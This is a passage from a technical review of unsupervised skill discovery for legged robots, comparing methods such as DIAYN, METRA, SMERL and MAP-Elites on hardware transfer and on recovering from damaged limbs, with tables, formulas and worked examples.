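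Scores on the benchmark improved quickly. In 2022, *CIC* scored 79% higher than the best earlier skill-based method and 18% higher than the best earlier method overall. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores from camera images, using a learned model of the environment. It notes that the environment barely changes between practice and test, which makes such a model easy to reuse. Pretraining still helped in a separate test with altered visuals and other perturbations.

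### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

In some newer comparisons, a controller learns to choose among frozen skills, as in the 2026 goal-reaching tests of METRA, CSF and GenDa. Park and colleagues also tested the humanoid in mazes. In the harder maze, GenDa reached the goal in 41% of attempts, CSF in 1% and METRA in none. They included DIAYN and CIC when comparing how much ground the skills cover, but not in these goal-reaching results. The tasks and measures differ from those of 2021, so the scores can't be compared directly to measure how far skill-based methods have progressed.

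Cathomen and colleagues tested frozen skills on rough ground in 2025. A simulated ANYmal, a quadruped with 12 motors, had 30 seconds to reach a goal up to 15 metres away and face in a given direction. The team had trained all the skills with its posture reward and joint penalties.

| What the controller commands | Reached the goal | Body collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN skills | 3% | 0% | 97% |
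| METRA skills | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| METRA skills for position, DIAYN skills for turning | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| A hand-tuned walking policy | 87% | 5% | 8% |
| The joints directly | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0% |

The DIAYN skills kept the robot safe but rarely got it to the goal, as one would expect from skills that move so little. The mixed set came close to the hand-tuned policy, but its success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. The skills had already trained on rough ground, so this mainly tests a new task on familiar terrain.

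### Twenty hours on a physical quadruped

In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained DADS skills directly on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 motors. To reduce the practice needed on a real machine, they added a replay buffer, which the original DADS lacked. On one simulated ant task, the new version needed about a quarter of the original's 16 million steps.

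Reusing old steps creates two problems. The reward depends on a prediction network that keeps changing, so the program recomputes the reward each time it uses a stored step. The old steps also come from an earlier policy. When the program trains the prediction network, it therefore weights each step by

w = π(a | s, z) / π_old(a | s, z), kept between 1/10 and 10.

An action counts double if the current policy is twice as likely to choose it as the old policy was. The weight doesn't correct for differences in the states the two policies visit, but the robot's buffer held only 10,000 steps, which limits this error.

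Two D'Kitty robots trained in a walled area 4 metres square while cameras tracked their positions. They took about 300,000 steps in 20 hours of effective training, including maintenance, spread over three days. The robots learned to stay upright in the first hour, had a regular gait after five or six hours, and could move reliably in different directions after about 16. The researchers then ran 20 randomly chosen skills for 10 seconds each. The robot travelled 2.17 metres on average and fell once. A planner also combined the skills to reach a goal without further training, but the paper shows only example paths and gives no success rate.

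People still had to do a lot of work, setting fallen robots upright, tightening screws and sometimes replacing motors. As the robots got better at walking, they ran out of room, so the researchers shortened the episodes from 200 steps to 60, which eventually hurt learning. The experiment shows that a purely unsupervised method can learn useful walking on hardware in a practical amount of time. It doesn't test whether skills survive a change in dynamics, because the robot used the skills on the same body it had learned them on. When a motor died, the researchers replaced it without testing the skills on the damaged robot.

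### From simulation to ANYmal

Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, trained skills in a simulator and then ran them unchanged on a physical ANYmal. They found that LSD and METRA made nearly every skill run as fast as possible, because the reward always grows with distance. Such skills are too aggressive for most robots and make it hard to stop at a target. Their method instead rewards the robot for matching the length of the label as well as its direction:

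r = 1 / (1 + σ‖N(φ(s′) − φ(s)) − z‖²),

where N is the number of steps in an episode and σ is a scaling constant. With 300 steps, a label of length 50 asks for a movement of 0.167 per step in the learned space, and a label of length 10 asks for 0.033. Moving faster than the label asks now lowers the reward.

As in METRA, the label for reaching a goal comes from the difference in φ between the goal and the current state. The robot updates the label at every step, and because the label's length now matters, the robot slows down as it approaches the goal and then stops. In simulation, METRA repeatedly overshot the target and eventually fell. The physical ANYmal reached two targets in succession and stopped at each, without further training. This convincingly shows that the skills can work on hardware, but it doesn't establish a success rate over many trials.

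The training also included penalties for collisions, jerky movement and poor posture. With the skill reward alone, the simulated robot fell down and rolled around. Ending the episode when its body touched the ground was enough for it to learn to walk. The remaining penalties made the walking more stable, and Atanassov and colleagues consider them necessary for the physical robot.

Cathomen and colleagues likewise transferred skills from simulation to a physical ANYmal without retraining. An operator set the parts of the label by hand, and the robot walked while pitching its body and crouched while turning. In simulation, removing the reward for a stable standing posture raised the share of steps with unwanted thigh contacts from 0.03% to 4.04%. It also made the skills harder to tell apart, so in this case the safety term also improved the skills.

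They also added mirrored copies of every experience to the training data, using the robot's symmetry. This made the skills easier to interpret, since a label for turning left had a matching label for turning right. It did not speed up learning, and it often lowered the scores of skills trained with METRA.

### Leaping, crawling and a hundred skills

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (Rho, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a method called SDAX to train a Unitree A1 robot to leap over gaps, climb onto platforms and crawl under obstacles. SDAX trains the skills on a task reward plus a weighted diversity reward, r_task + λ · r_diversity. During training, λ rises when the policy update that the diversity reward favours would also improve the task reward, and falls otherwise. With METRA as the diversity reward, the robot learned all three tasks in simulation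 and did better than with the task reward alone. With the diversity reward alone, it learned nothing useful.

The skills converged on similar solutions during training, so the share of randomly chosen labels that produced a successful leap rose from 43% early on to 97% by the end. The same happened to a lesser extent in climbing and crawling. This convergence is convenient on an intact robot, because almost any label works, but it leaves few alternatives if the robot is damaged.

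Before moving to hardware, Rho and colleagues trained the policy further in simulation with sensor noise and varied dynamics. The physical A1 then leapt over a 46-centimetre gap, climbed a 25-centimetre platform and crawled under an obstacle 27 centimetres off the ground. It also crawled on wood and on a rubber mat, which is direct evidence of transfer across surfaces, but only for one behaviour and two fairly easy surfaces.

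The February 2026 study *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* trained 100 skills for the same type of robot without a task reward. It measured coverage by dividing the range of each velocity and tilt measurement into 50 bins and counting the bins that the skills reached. The skills reached 58.7% of the bins with three discriminators, 49.6% with the best single discriminator, which used only velocities and the direction of gravity, and 22.2% with a single discriminator that received every measurement. The last version's reward rose fastest, but most of its skills were static poses, as one would expect from DIAYN's objective. The measure treats each quantity separately, so it doesn't show how many combinations of speed and posture the robot learned. Photographs show the skills running on a physical A1, but the study gives no success or fall rates for the hardware.

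### What people added

All five hardware projects relied on some human knowledge, even when they used no task reward.

| Study | Features chosen for the diversity reward | Safety and posture | Task reward | Skills after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Position on the floor | Episode ends if the robot tilts more than about 25° | None | Unchanged |
| Atanassov and colleagues | None; the full state, including position | Penalties for collisions, energy use, tilt and wrong body height | None | Unchanged |
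| Cathomen and colleagues | User splits the state and picks a method for each part | Standing-posture reward; joint penalties; mirror symmetry | None | Unchanged |
| Rho and colleagues | Body height or forward speed, depending on the task | Penalties for torque and exceeding joint limits | Move forward at a set speed | Trained further in simulation, then unchanged on the robot |
| *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots* | Velocities, gravity direction, and joint angles and speeds, each with its own discriminator | Penalties for collisions, bouncing, tilting and jerky movement | None | Unchanged |

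These additions are reasonable for a healthy robot, but some could hinder a damaged one. A robot with a dead leg may have to lean, carry its body lower or let the leg drag, and posture and collision penalties discourage all three. Symmetry may also be a problem. When Cathomen and colleagues tried to teach ANYmal to lift individual feet, the mirrored data suppressed this. Without mirroring, the robot learned to lift one foot but not the others. Neither version learned to do without whichever leg it chose, an ability it would need if a leg failed.

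### Why a real robot is only a mild change

Simulated masses, friction, delays and motor strength differ slightly from the real ones. Researchers therefore often use *domain randomisation*, which varies these quantities during training so that the policy has to cope with a range of dynamics. In their final round of training, Rho and colleagues varied motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal, so in the earlier notation for damage, m multiplies each motor's torque by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. A dead motor has a factor of zero, far outside that range.

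The way these robots control their motors makes small errors easier to handle. On ANYmal and the A1, the policy outputs target joint angles, and a simple controller applies more torque the farther a joint is from its target. The 2026 study's controller applies 20 newton-metres per radian of error, so a joint holding a steady load of 4 newton-metres settles 0.20 radians, or about 11 degrees, short of its target. At 90% motor strength the error is 0.22 radians, and at 50% it is 0.40. The policy can observe a small sag and correct for it, but a dead motor produces no torque however large the error, and the joint gives way.

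Successful transfer to a real robot therefore makes it plausible that the same skills would tolerate a slightly weaker motor, but it gives little evidence about whether they would tolerate a dead motor, a locked joint or a missing leg. It is also weak evidence that diversity makes a robot robust, since feedback, safety terms and domain randomisation could explain the transfer. None of these studies compared a varied set of skills on hardware with a single policy trained with the same safety terms and randomisation.

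## Why should a varied set of skills help a damaged body, and when does the argument hold?

Kumar and colleagues wanted agents to handle changes that were larger than the move from a simulator to a real robot and that never appeared in training. They argue that an agent that knows several good ways to do a task can switch to another when a change spoils some of them. Their method, SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), adds DIAYN's reward to a task reward. They also ran the same tests on DIAYN alone, so their paper contains some evidence about a purely unsupervised method.

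### Many paths through a forest

Kumar and colleagues compare the problem to crossing a forest. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning finds the shortest path and keeps only that one. A person who crosses the forest often also remembers some longer paths, and can take one of them when the shortest is blocked, even without having practised with blocked paths.

Written as an objective, the aim is to find a set of policies Π that maximises

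min over changed worlds M′ of [ max over π in Π of R_M′(π) ],

where R_M′(π) is the return of policy π in the changed world M′. The robot uses whichever of its policies works best in M′, and the set is only as good as its result in the worst such world. The submitted version of the paper added up the returns over all the changed worlds. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Kumar and colleagues, pointed out that a sum could hide very bad results in a few worlds, and the published version uses the minimum. The same reviewer noted that the objective has a trivial solution if the set can be any size, which is to keep every possible policy. A damaged robot can't try every possible policy, so the set has to be small and well chosen.

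### A bonus with a switch

The agent trains in a single world and can't compute returns in worlds it hasn't seen. SMERL therefore solves a substitute problem in the training world:

maximise I(τ; z), subject to R(π_z) ≥ R(π*) − ε for every label z.

Here τ is the trajectory, π_z is the skill under label z, π* is the best policy in training, and ε is how much return a skill may give up. The skills should be as distinguishable as possible, but each must do the task almost as well as π*.

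To make this practical, Kumar and colleagues replace I(τ; z) with the sum, over all steps, of the mutual information between the label and the state at that step. This lets them reuse DIAYN's discriminator. The sum is not a lower bound on I(τ; z) in general, although they call it one. With five labels, I(τ; z) is at most log 5 = 1.61 nats, while the sum over 200 steps could reach 322 nats. The average over the steps is a valid lower bound, and for episodes of fixed length, using the sum instead only changes the scale of the bonus.

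The reward at each step is

r_SMERL = r + α · 1[R ≥ R* − ε] · (log q(z | s) − log p(z)),

where r is the task reward, R is the return of the whole episode and R* is the best return in training. The bracketed term is a switch. It equals 1 if the episode's return came within ε of the best, and 0 otherwise. The last factor is DIAYN's reward, and α sets its weight.

In the main experiments α was 10 and ε was 10% of the best return. If the best return on a simulated walking robot is 900 over 200 steps, the threshold is 810. A skill that earns 850 gets about 4.25 of task reward per step. If the discriminator gives its label a probability of 0.9, the skill also gets a bonus of 10 × log(0.9 × 5) = 15.0 per step, more than three times as much. A skill that earns 800 gets no bonus, however distinctive it is. The agent therefore has a strong reason to give up a little speed for a recognisable gait,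 as long as its return stays above the threshold.

The program needs a value for R* before it can apply the switch. Kumar and colleagues got one by training an ordinary soft actor-critic agent and using its return, so the task has to be solved once before SMERL can start, as one reviewer complained. Another asked how anyone could choose ε without some changed worlds to test it in. In practice, the researchers used one to tune both α and ε. They tried several values on the half-cheetah with a single random seed and scored them in a world with an obstacle 0.2 units high, which is within the range of their later tests. They tuned the main rival methods in the same world, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but SMERL's settings were chosen with some information about the kind of change it would face.

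After a change, the robot chose a skill by few-shot selection, trying each of its five skills for one episode. The researchers then ran the chosen skill five more times and reported the average.

### What a dead leg does to the two conditions

Kumar and colleagues state precisely which changes their theory covers. Let π′* be the best policy in the changed world. The theory applies if

1. R(π*) − R(π′*) ≤ ε, so the changed world's best policy is also nearly the best in training, and
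2. π′* produces the same distribution of trajectories in both worlds.

A forest path blocked by a fallen tree meets both conditions. The best remaining path is only slightly longer, and the fallen tree doesn't change how a person walks along it.

Suppose one of an ant's legs is dead, and one of its gaits leaves that leg limp and pushes with the other three. This gait never sends torque to the dead motors, so m(a) = a and the damage doesn't change its trajectories. Both conditions hold if the gait's return in training was within ε of the best and no other gait does better on the damaged body.

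The second condition is stricter than it sounds. An ant that runs on three legs while holding the fourth in the air still needs the fourth leg's motors to hold it there. If those motors fail, the leg drops and drags. The table below lists the gaits whose trajectories would stay the same after each of several changes.

| Change | Gaits that are unaffected |
|---|---|
| Dead motor | Those that never send torque to that motor |
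| Locked joint | Those that already hold the joint at the angle where it locks |
| Missing leg | Practically none, since the body's weight and balance change |
| Obstacle | Those that already step over it or go around it |

The first condition can also fail. If the best four-legged gait earns 900 and the limp-leg gait earns 600, the loss is 300, far more than the 90 that SMERL allowed. Training would give the limp-leg gait no diversity bonus, so the robot would probably not learn it. A larger ε would allow that gait, but in Kumar and colleagues' sensitivity test on the half-cheetah, an ε of 10% gave more robust skills than 20% or 30%. That test used one seed and tested obstacles and shoves instead of dead motors, so it doesn't show which value is best for leg damage.

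On some bodies, every good gait uses the damaged part. The hopper has only one leg, and any policy that suits a hopper with a disabled hip would probably suit a healthy one poorly. In *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2022) permanently disabled the hopper's foot joint. SMERL and two other diversity methods each kept the best of ten policies, and all three scored almost exactly 1,000, about the score a hopper gets for standing still in the standard benchmark. The researchers suggest that having only one leg limits the hopper's possible gaits.

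A robot can still benefit from varied skills when the conditions fail. The conditions guarantee that the best policy for the damaged body is among the near-optimal ones, but the robot may not need the best policy. If the damage leaves any one skill's trajectories unchanged and the task is the same, that skill's return is the same as in training, which is at least R* − ε. A gait designed for the damaged body might still do better.

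The forest comparison makes damage look easier to overcome than it is. Kumar and colleagues expect their assumption to hold when a change affects only a few nearby states and another good path exists. A fallen tree affects only the states near it, but a dead motor affects every step of every gait that uses it.

### Four propositions and their small print

The theory links the set of all changed worlds that meet the two conditions to the set of all deterministic policies whose return in training is within ε of the best.

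The best policy of every such world is in the set of near-optimal policies (Proposition 1). This follows from the first condition.

Conversely, by Proposition 2, every near-optimal policy is the best policy for some world that meets the conditions. The paper's proof alters the dynamics, but a simpler argument keeps them fixed and adds a heavy penalty for every action the policy would not take. The policy's trajectories stay the same, and no other policy can beat it. An agent that could face any of these worlds therefore can't safely discard any near-optimal policy. Most of these worlds would be bizarre, though, and few would resemble a broken robot.

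Proposition 3 replaces the search over worlds with a search over trajectories. To do as well as possible in the worst of the changed worlds, the agent needs a set of skills that can reproduce the trajectories of every near-optimal policy. It can learn these skills in the training world because, under the second condition, the trajectories are the same there as in the changed world.

Maximising I(τ; z) under the near-optimality constraint produces such a set if there are enough labels (Proposition 4). If there are as many labels as near-optimal policies, and no two labels may share a policy, every near-optimal policy gets a label.

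"Enough labels" means at least as many labels as near-optimal policies, which is a demanding requirement. A problem with 10 states and two equally good actions in each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies, and a robot with continuous torques has infinitely many. The experiments used five labels. The analysis also assumes discrete states and actions, and the proof of Proposition 4 assumes that the dynamics are deterministic.

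With only five labels, the choice of gaits matters a great deal, and mutual information doesn't help to make it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that with too few labels they would need some measure of distance between trajectories. SMERL has no such measure. It inherits DIAYN's discriminator, which can distinguish skills as well by a gap of 4 centimetres as by one of 10 metres. Five fast gaits that differ in the tilt of the torso could therefore earn the full bonus even if they all push off with the same leg.

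### Obstacles, shoves and motors that cut out

In the first experiment, a point had to travel from one corner of a 4-by-4 arena to the opposite corner. SMERL learned six skills that took clearly different routes to the goal. Soft actor-critic, given the same six skill labels but no reward for using them differently, nearly always went straight to the goal.

The main experiments used the half-cheetah, the two-legged walker and the hopper. The half-cheetah had to reach a point 3 units away within 500 steps. The other two had to move forward at a speed of 5, in episodes of 200 steps. Each method trained on the unchanged body with three random seeds, and Kumar and colleagues then made three kinds of change:

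- They put an obstacle up to 0.6 units high in the robot's way.
- They applied a force to one joint from step 10 to step 15.
- They switched off some of the motors from step 10 for up to 100 steps. This affected four of the half-cheetah's six motors, two of the walker's six and two of the hopper's three.

The motor failure is temporary, and the half-cheetah has all its motors working for at least 390 of its 500 steps. The failure also fits the theory poorly, since it is hard to imagine a half-cheetah gait that never uses four of its six motors. A skill that does well here has probably left the robot in a posture from which it can recover when the power returns, which is useful but different from having a gait that works without the disabled motors.

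SMERL was at least as robust as soft actor-critic on all three bodies and under all three kinds of change. As the changes grew, its performance fell more slowly than soft actor-critic's. Soft actor-critic with five labels usually beat the version with one policy, so part of the benefit comes from having several attempts. SMERL's advantage over the five-label version is the evidence that diversity itself helps.

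The researchers also tested robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second network applies forces to the robot during training. This method was given five times as much practice as the others. It handled forces and motor failure better than a single soft actor-critic policy, but did worse with obstacles, which its adversary could not imitate. This supports the case for SMERL, which doesn't require guessing what will go wrong.

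### Five skills and a shove

Kumar and colleagues list the return of each of SMERL's five half-cheetah skills, from one seed, under forces of increasing size.

| Force | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Best skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 | 5 |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 | 5 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 | 1 |
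| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 | 3 |
| 700 | −1046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1758.8 | −913.9 | 3 |
| 900 | −1249.3 | −1238.3 | −1425.1 | −1264.4 | −1282.5 | 2 |

The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, so a robot that stayed 3 units away for all 500 steps would score −1,500. Without any force, skill 5 is the best and skill 3 the worst. At a force of 500, however, skill 3 scores −283.7, an average distance of 0.57 from the goal, while skill 5 scores −669.5, an average of 1.34. A robot that had kept only its best skill from training would therefore have been more than twice as far from the goal on average as one that could switch to skill 3. At a force of 900, even the best skill stays 2.5 units away on average, so having a choice of skills no longer helps much.

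Skill 3's rise from last to first is probably less dramatic than it looks, because the −133.1 may just be one bad run. In five worlds with obstacles of different heights, the same skill scored between −71.9 and −88.2, much like the others. We can draw a safer conclusion from skill 5, which was the best in training but second from last at a force of 300.

The hopper gives a cleaner example. Its skill 1 scored highest without any force, at 663.9, but fell to 191.0 under a force of 90. Skill 5 scored 630.8 without the force and 635.2 with it. Skill 5 is almost exactly the kind of skill the theory describes, since it scored 5% below the best skill in training and the change barely affected it.

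Choosing a new skill for each condition doesn't always help. Skill 5 was the best half-cheetah skill at every obstacle height, and the walker's best skill in training stayed the best up to a force of 50. All these figures come from single seeds.

### Where a plain sum did better

Kumar and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards together at all times instead of using the switch, with a weight of 0.5 on DIAYN's reward. The sum did no better than SMERL in most tests, but it did better on the walker with motor failure and somewhat better on the walker with an obstacle. Motor failure was the only test that involved damage, so the switch did worse than the sum on one of the three bodies in that test.

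The paper gives no explanation, but the size of the bonus suggests one. With five labels and a weight of 0.5, the bonus is at most 0.8 per step, and the walker's task reward is about 4.5. Adding the two can therefore make it worthwhile to give up as much as 18% of the task reward for a recognisable gait, while SMERL's switch limits that loss to 10%. The walker may have needed a spare gait that gives up between 10% and 18%.

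In most of the tests, every method failed when the changes were large. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to their first condition. For the walker under various forces, they measured how much return the best policy for the changed world would lose in the training world. The larger this loss, the worse SMERL did. That agrees with the theory, but a stronger force makes the task harder for any agent, so the same pattern could appear even if the condition had no effect.

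A reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper suspected that the test environments had been designed to suit the method, and doubted that it would improve much on domain randomisation. The published experiments don't compare the two.

### Later tests of the same idea

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of combining a task reward with a diversity reward. Every method used the same diversity reward, based on the average positions and velocities of the joints, so the paper's version of SMERL keeps the switch but not DIAYN's discriminator. Each method learned ten skills for a simulated walker, with 20 seeds. In one test, two joints lost power every 50 steps. The walker tried each skill ten times, for a total of 100 episodes, which makes the choice of skill much less noisy than one trial each would.

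DOMiNO adjusts the weight on the task reward separately for each skill, raising it when the skill falls below 90% of the best return. Under the larger changes, which also included altered physics, DOMiNO earned 1.5 to 2 times as much as a single policy. The switch could also produce good sets of skills, but it was hard to tune. A weight that worked for ten skills gave no diversity for any other number of skills. A plain sum was worse because it jumped from all diversity to all performance with little in between.

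Xu and colleagues simulated a more realistic injury by disabling a joint for the whole episode. Their comparison includes ten ordinary policies trained independently, with no diversity reward. For every method, they tested each of the ten policies for 20 episodes and kept the best one, then averaged the scores over eight seeds.

| Disabled joint | Ten independent policies | SMERL | Xu and colleagues' method |
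|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, knee | 2,868 | 2,308 | 3,060 |
| Walker, ankle | 1,006 | 1,010 | 1,342 |
| Ant, hip | 2,222 | 2,148 | 2,534 |
| Ant, ankle | 1,119 | 1,177 | 1,365 |

SMERL did no better than the independent policies, and it did clearly worse in the walker's knee test. Networks that start from different random weights tend to learn somewhat different gaits anyway, and on the ant the independent policies were as diverse as SMERL's by the researchers' measure. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, the five soft actor-critic policies shared one network and may have been nearly identical, which would have made SMERL's diversity look more valuable. But Xu and colleagues copied SMERL's settings from the original paper and used a different learning algorithm, so poor tuning may explain some of the result.

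The paper's own method, Diversity in Regulation, rewards a more relevant kind of difference than SMERL does. SMERL rewards policies for reaching different states, while a robot with a dead leg needs a different way of reaching the same ones. Diversity in Regulation trains policies one after another. For each finished policy, a network learns to predict the action from the movement it caused, without the readings from some or all of the legs. A new policy earns a bonus when these networks predict its actions poorly, so it can move its torso just as the earlier policies did and still be rewarded for using its legs differently.

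Such spare gaits do exist on more complicated bodies. In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid to run fast while matching a chosen description of its behaviour. Using one of its skills, the humanoid kept walking after the motor in its left knee failed completely, and still earned a return above 5,000.

It remains unclear how much worse than the best skill a spare skill should be allowed to be. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) compared thousands of walking skills that had to be safe but not near-optimal with eight that had to be near-optimal. On a simulated quadruped, the larger set did better after damage to an upper-leg joint, and the smaller set did better after whole legs had failed. This is surprising, because a severe injury seems to call for more unusual gaits. Both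 methods used a task reward.

*Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) applies the principle behind the switch by fine-tuning robot policies with a bonus for variety that only successful attempts can earn. The bonus guides learning but provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. SMERL does change which policies are optimal, because it rewards skills for variety even when they give up some return to achieve it.

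### DIAYN without a task

Kumar and colleagues also trained DIAYN with five labels and no task reward, then put it through the same tests. After each change, it had the same opportunity as SMERL to pick its best skill. The results, which are in an appendix, show that DIAYN's skills were varied but only occasionally solved the task.

This is direct evidence about a purely unsupervised method, but it is weak evidence about damage, because skills that seldom reach the goal on a healthy body have little performance to lose. Five labels are also few for DIAYN, which often had 50 in its original experiments. A larger set would have been more likely to include a useful run, but it would have required more trials.

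An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the task reward contributes. Suppose one in ten distinguishable behaviours does the task well, and one in four of those would still do so after the loss of a particular leg. If a reward-free method picked its skills at random from all distinguishable behaviours, each skill would have a 1 in 40 chance of doing the task well after the damage. A set of five skills would include at least one that did so 12% of the time, and a set of 50 would 72% of the time. If training with the task reward ensured that every skill did the task well before the damage, each skill's chance would rise to 1 in 4, and a set of five would include at least one that still worked 76% of the time.

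Neither kind of method really picks skills at random. DIAYN often settles on poses, and the three-room example showed that even a perfect solution can leave out the policy a task needs. DIAYN's reward doesn't push skills towards a high return on any particular task, so it can meet the first condition only by luck, whereas SMERL is designed to meet it. Neither method addresses the second condition, because neither rewards a skill for not relying on a limb.

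## How does a damaged robot find a behaviour that still works?

After an injury, a robot with five skills can try each of them once, as the SMERL robots did. A large repertoire takes too long to test that way. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot about 13,000 gaits, which would take 29 hours to test at 8 seconds each. Their algorithm, Intelligent Trial and Error, usually needed about eight trials. It is a quality-diversity method that uses a task score both to build the repertoire and to search it, so its results don't directly apply to purely unsupervised methods such as DIAYN.

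### Filling the repertoire

The repertoire comes from an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes it in full. The user chooses a performance measure and a behaviour descriptor. For the hexapod, performance was the distance walked in five seconds, and the descriptor was the share of time each of the six feet touched the ground. Rounding each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, called *cells*. Each cell holds at most one controller, here a list of 36 numbers that set how the joints swing.

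The algorithm works as follows:

1. It generates some random controllers (400 for the hexapod), simulates each one and puts it in the cell that matches its descriptor.
2. It picks a stored controller at random, copies it and randomly changes parts of the copy. Each of the hexapod's 36 numbers had a 5% chance of changing, so a copy differed from its parent in about two of them.
3. It simulates the copy and measures its speed and descriptor.
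4. If the matching cell is empty, the copy goes in. If not, the faster of the two controllers keeps the place.
5. It returns to step 2.

Suppose a robot walks at 0.30 metres per second with a gait that uses all six legs equally, and at 0.18 with an altered copy of that gait that keeps one leg in the air. The copy belongs in a different cell. If the gait already there reaches only 0.12, the copy replaces it, even though it is slower than the original. Each gait is compared only with others of the same type, so the repertoire can keep a slow limp whose return would be too far below the best to earn SMERL's diversity bonus.

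Copying good gaits works far better than generating random ones. After 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites had filled 83% of the cells with gaits averaging 0.22 metres per second, while random generation had filled 55% with gaits averaging 0.06. The final repertoires took 40 million simulations each, or about two weeks on a 16-core computer, but a robot design needs this only once. Some cells stay empty, either because no controller could produce that behaviour or because the search never finds one. The researchers expected the cell for gaits in which no foot touches the ground to stay empty. But according to *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"*, published by Loria, the French laboratory where one of them later worked, the algorithm filled it with a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and crawls on its elbows.

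The simulated robot is never damaged during this process. But because the descriptor has a separate entry for every leg, the algorithm looks for gaits that hardly use the front left leg, others that hardly use the middle right leg, and so on.

### Three trials with a weak leg

The speeds of the healthy simulated robot serve as the first predictions for the damaged one. Many will be wrong, so the algorithm corrects them with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every gait an expected speed and an uncertainty. The model assumes that damage affects similar gaits in similar ways. After some trials, the expected speed of gait x is

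μ(x) = M(x) + kᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m).

M(x) is the gait's speed in the healthy simulation. The list y contains the speeds measured on the damaged robot, and m contains the simulated speeds of the same gaits. The list k gives the similarity between x and each gait already tried, and the table K gives the similarities among the tried gaits, with 0.001 added along its diagonal for measurement noise. Similarity depends on the distance d between two descriptors:

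k(d) = (1 + √5·d/ρ + 5d²/(3ρ²)) · exp(−√5·d/ρ), with ρ = 0.4.

It is 1 for identical descriptors, 0.75 at a distance of 0.25, 0.39 at 0.5 and 0.06 at 1. The uncertainty σ(x) starts at 1 and shrinks near gaits the robot has tried:

σ²(x) = 1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k.

The robot next tries the gait with the highest μ + 0.05σ. Using both the expected result and its uncertainty to choose each trial is called *Bayesian optimisation*. The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest current prediction, or after 20 trials.

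This example compares three gaits that differ only in how much they use a weakened leg. The speeds are invented, but the settings come from the hexapod experiment.

| Gait | Time the weak leg is on the ground | Prediction at the start | After trial 1 (A runs at 0.10) | After trial 2 (C runs at 0.12) | After trial 3 (B runs at 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
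| B | 25% | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| C | 0% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

All three gaits are equally uncertain at the start, so the robot tries A, which has the highest predicted speed. The robot runs 0.30 slower than predicted. B's descriptor is 0.25 away from A's, so B's predicted speed falls by 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.23. C's descriptor is 0.5 away from A's, so C's predicted speed falls by only 0.12.

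B and C now have almost the same expected speed, 0.164 and 0.163. But C is less like A, so its speed is more uncertain, with a σ of 0.92 compared with 0.66 for B. C's score is 0.163 + 0.046 = 0.209, while B's is 0.197, so the robot tries C and measures 0.12. That lowers B's prediction from 0.164 to 0.141. The search continues because 0.12 is less than 90% of 0.141. The robot then tries B and measures 0.22. No other gait has a higher prediction, so the search ends.

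The setting ρ controls how far the result of one trial spreads through the repertoire's predictions. At 0.2, a trial has no noticeable effect on the other predictions. At 0.4 it changes about 10% of them, and at 0.8 about 80%. A high value speeds up the search, but one bad trial may then rule out a good gait.

### A hexapod and an arm

Cully and colleagues tested a physical hexapod with 18 motors. They ran the search five times with each of eight separately built repertoires, and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three. The table gives the median speeds of the gaits the search found, in metres per second.

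| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The researchers count the makeshift repair as one of five kinds of damage. For the other four, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The paper's headline figure of under two minutes is typical but not guaranteed, since the 95th percentile was 134 seconds. In 2 of the 240 experiments, the robot used all 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule.

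The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it couldn't adapt. A better comparison is with versions of the algorithm that had parts removed, which were tested on a simulated hexapod that lost each of its legs in turn.

| Method | Speed after 17 trials | Speed after 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random picks from the repertoire | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation in the repertoire, without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
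| Bayesian optimisation of the 36 numbers, without a repertoire | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Most of the benefit comes from having the repertoire. After 17 trials, picking gaits from it at random reaches about 80% of the walking speed that the full algorithm achieves, because every stored gait is the fastest of its type that MAP-Elites found. Picking at random from a set of DIAYN skills would probably do much worse, since many of those skills are poses.

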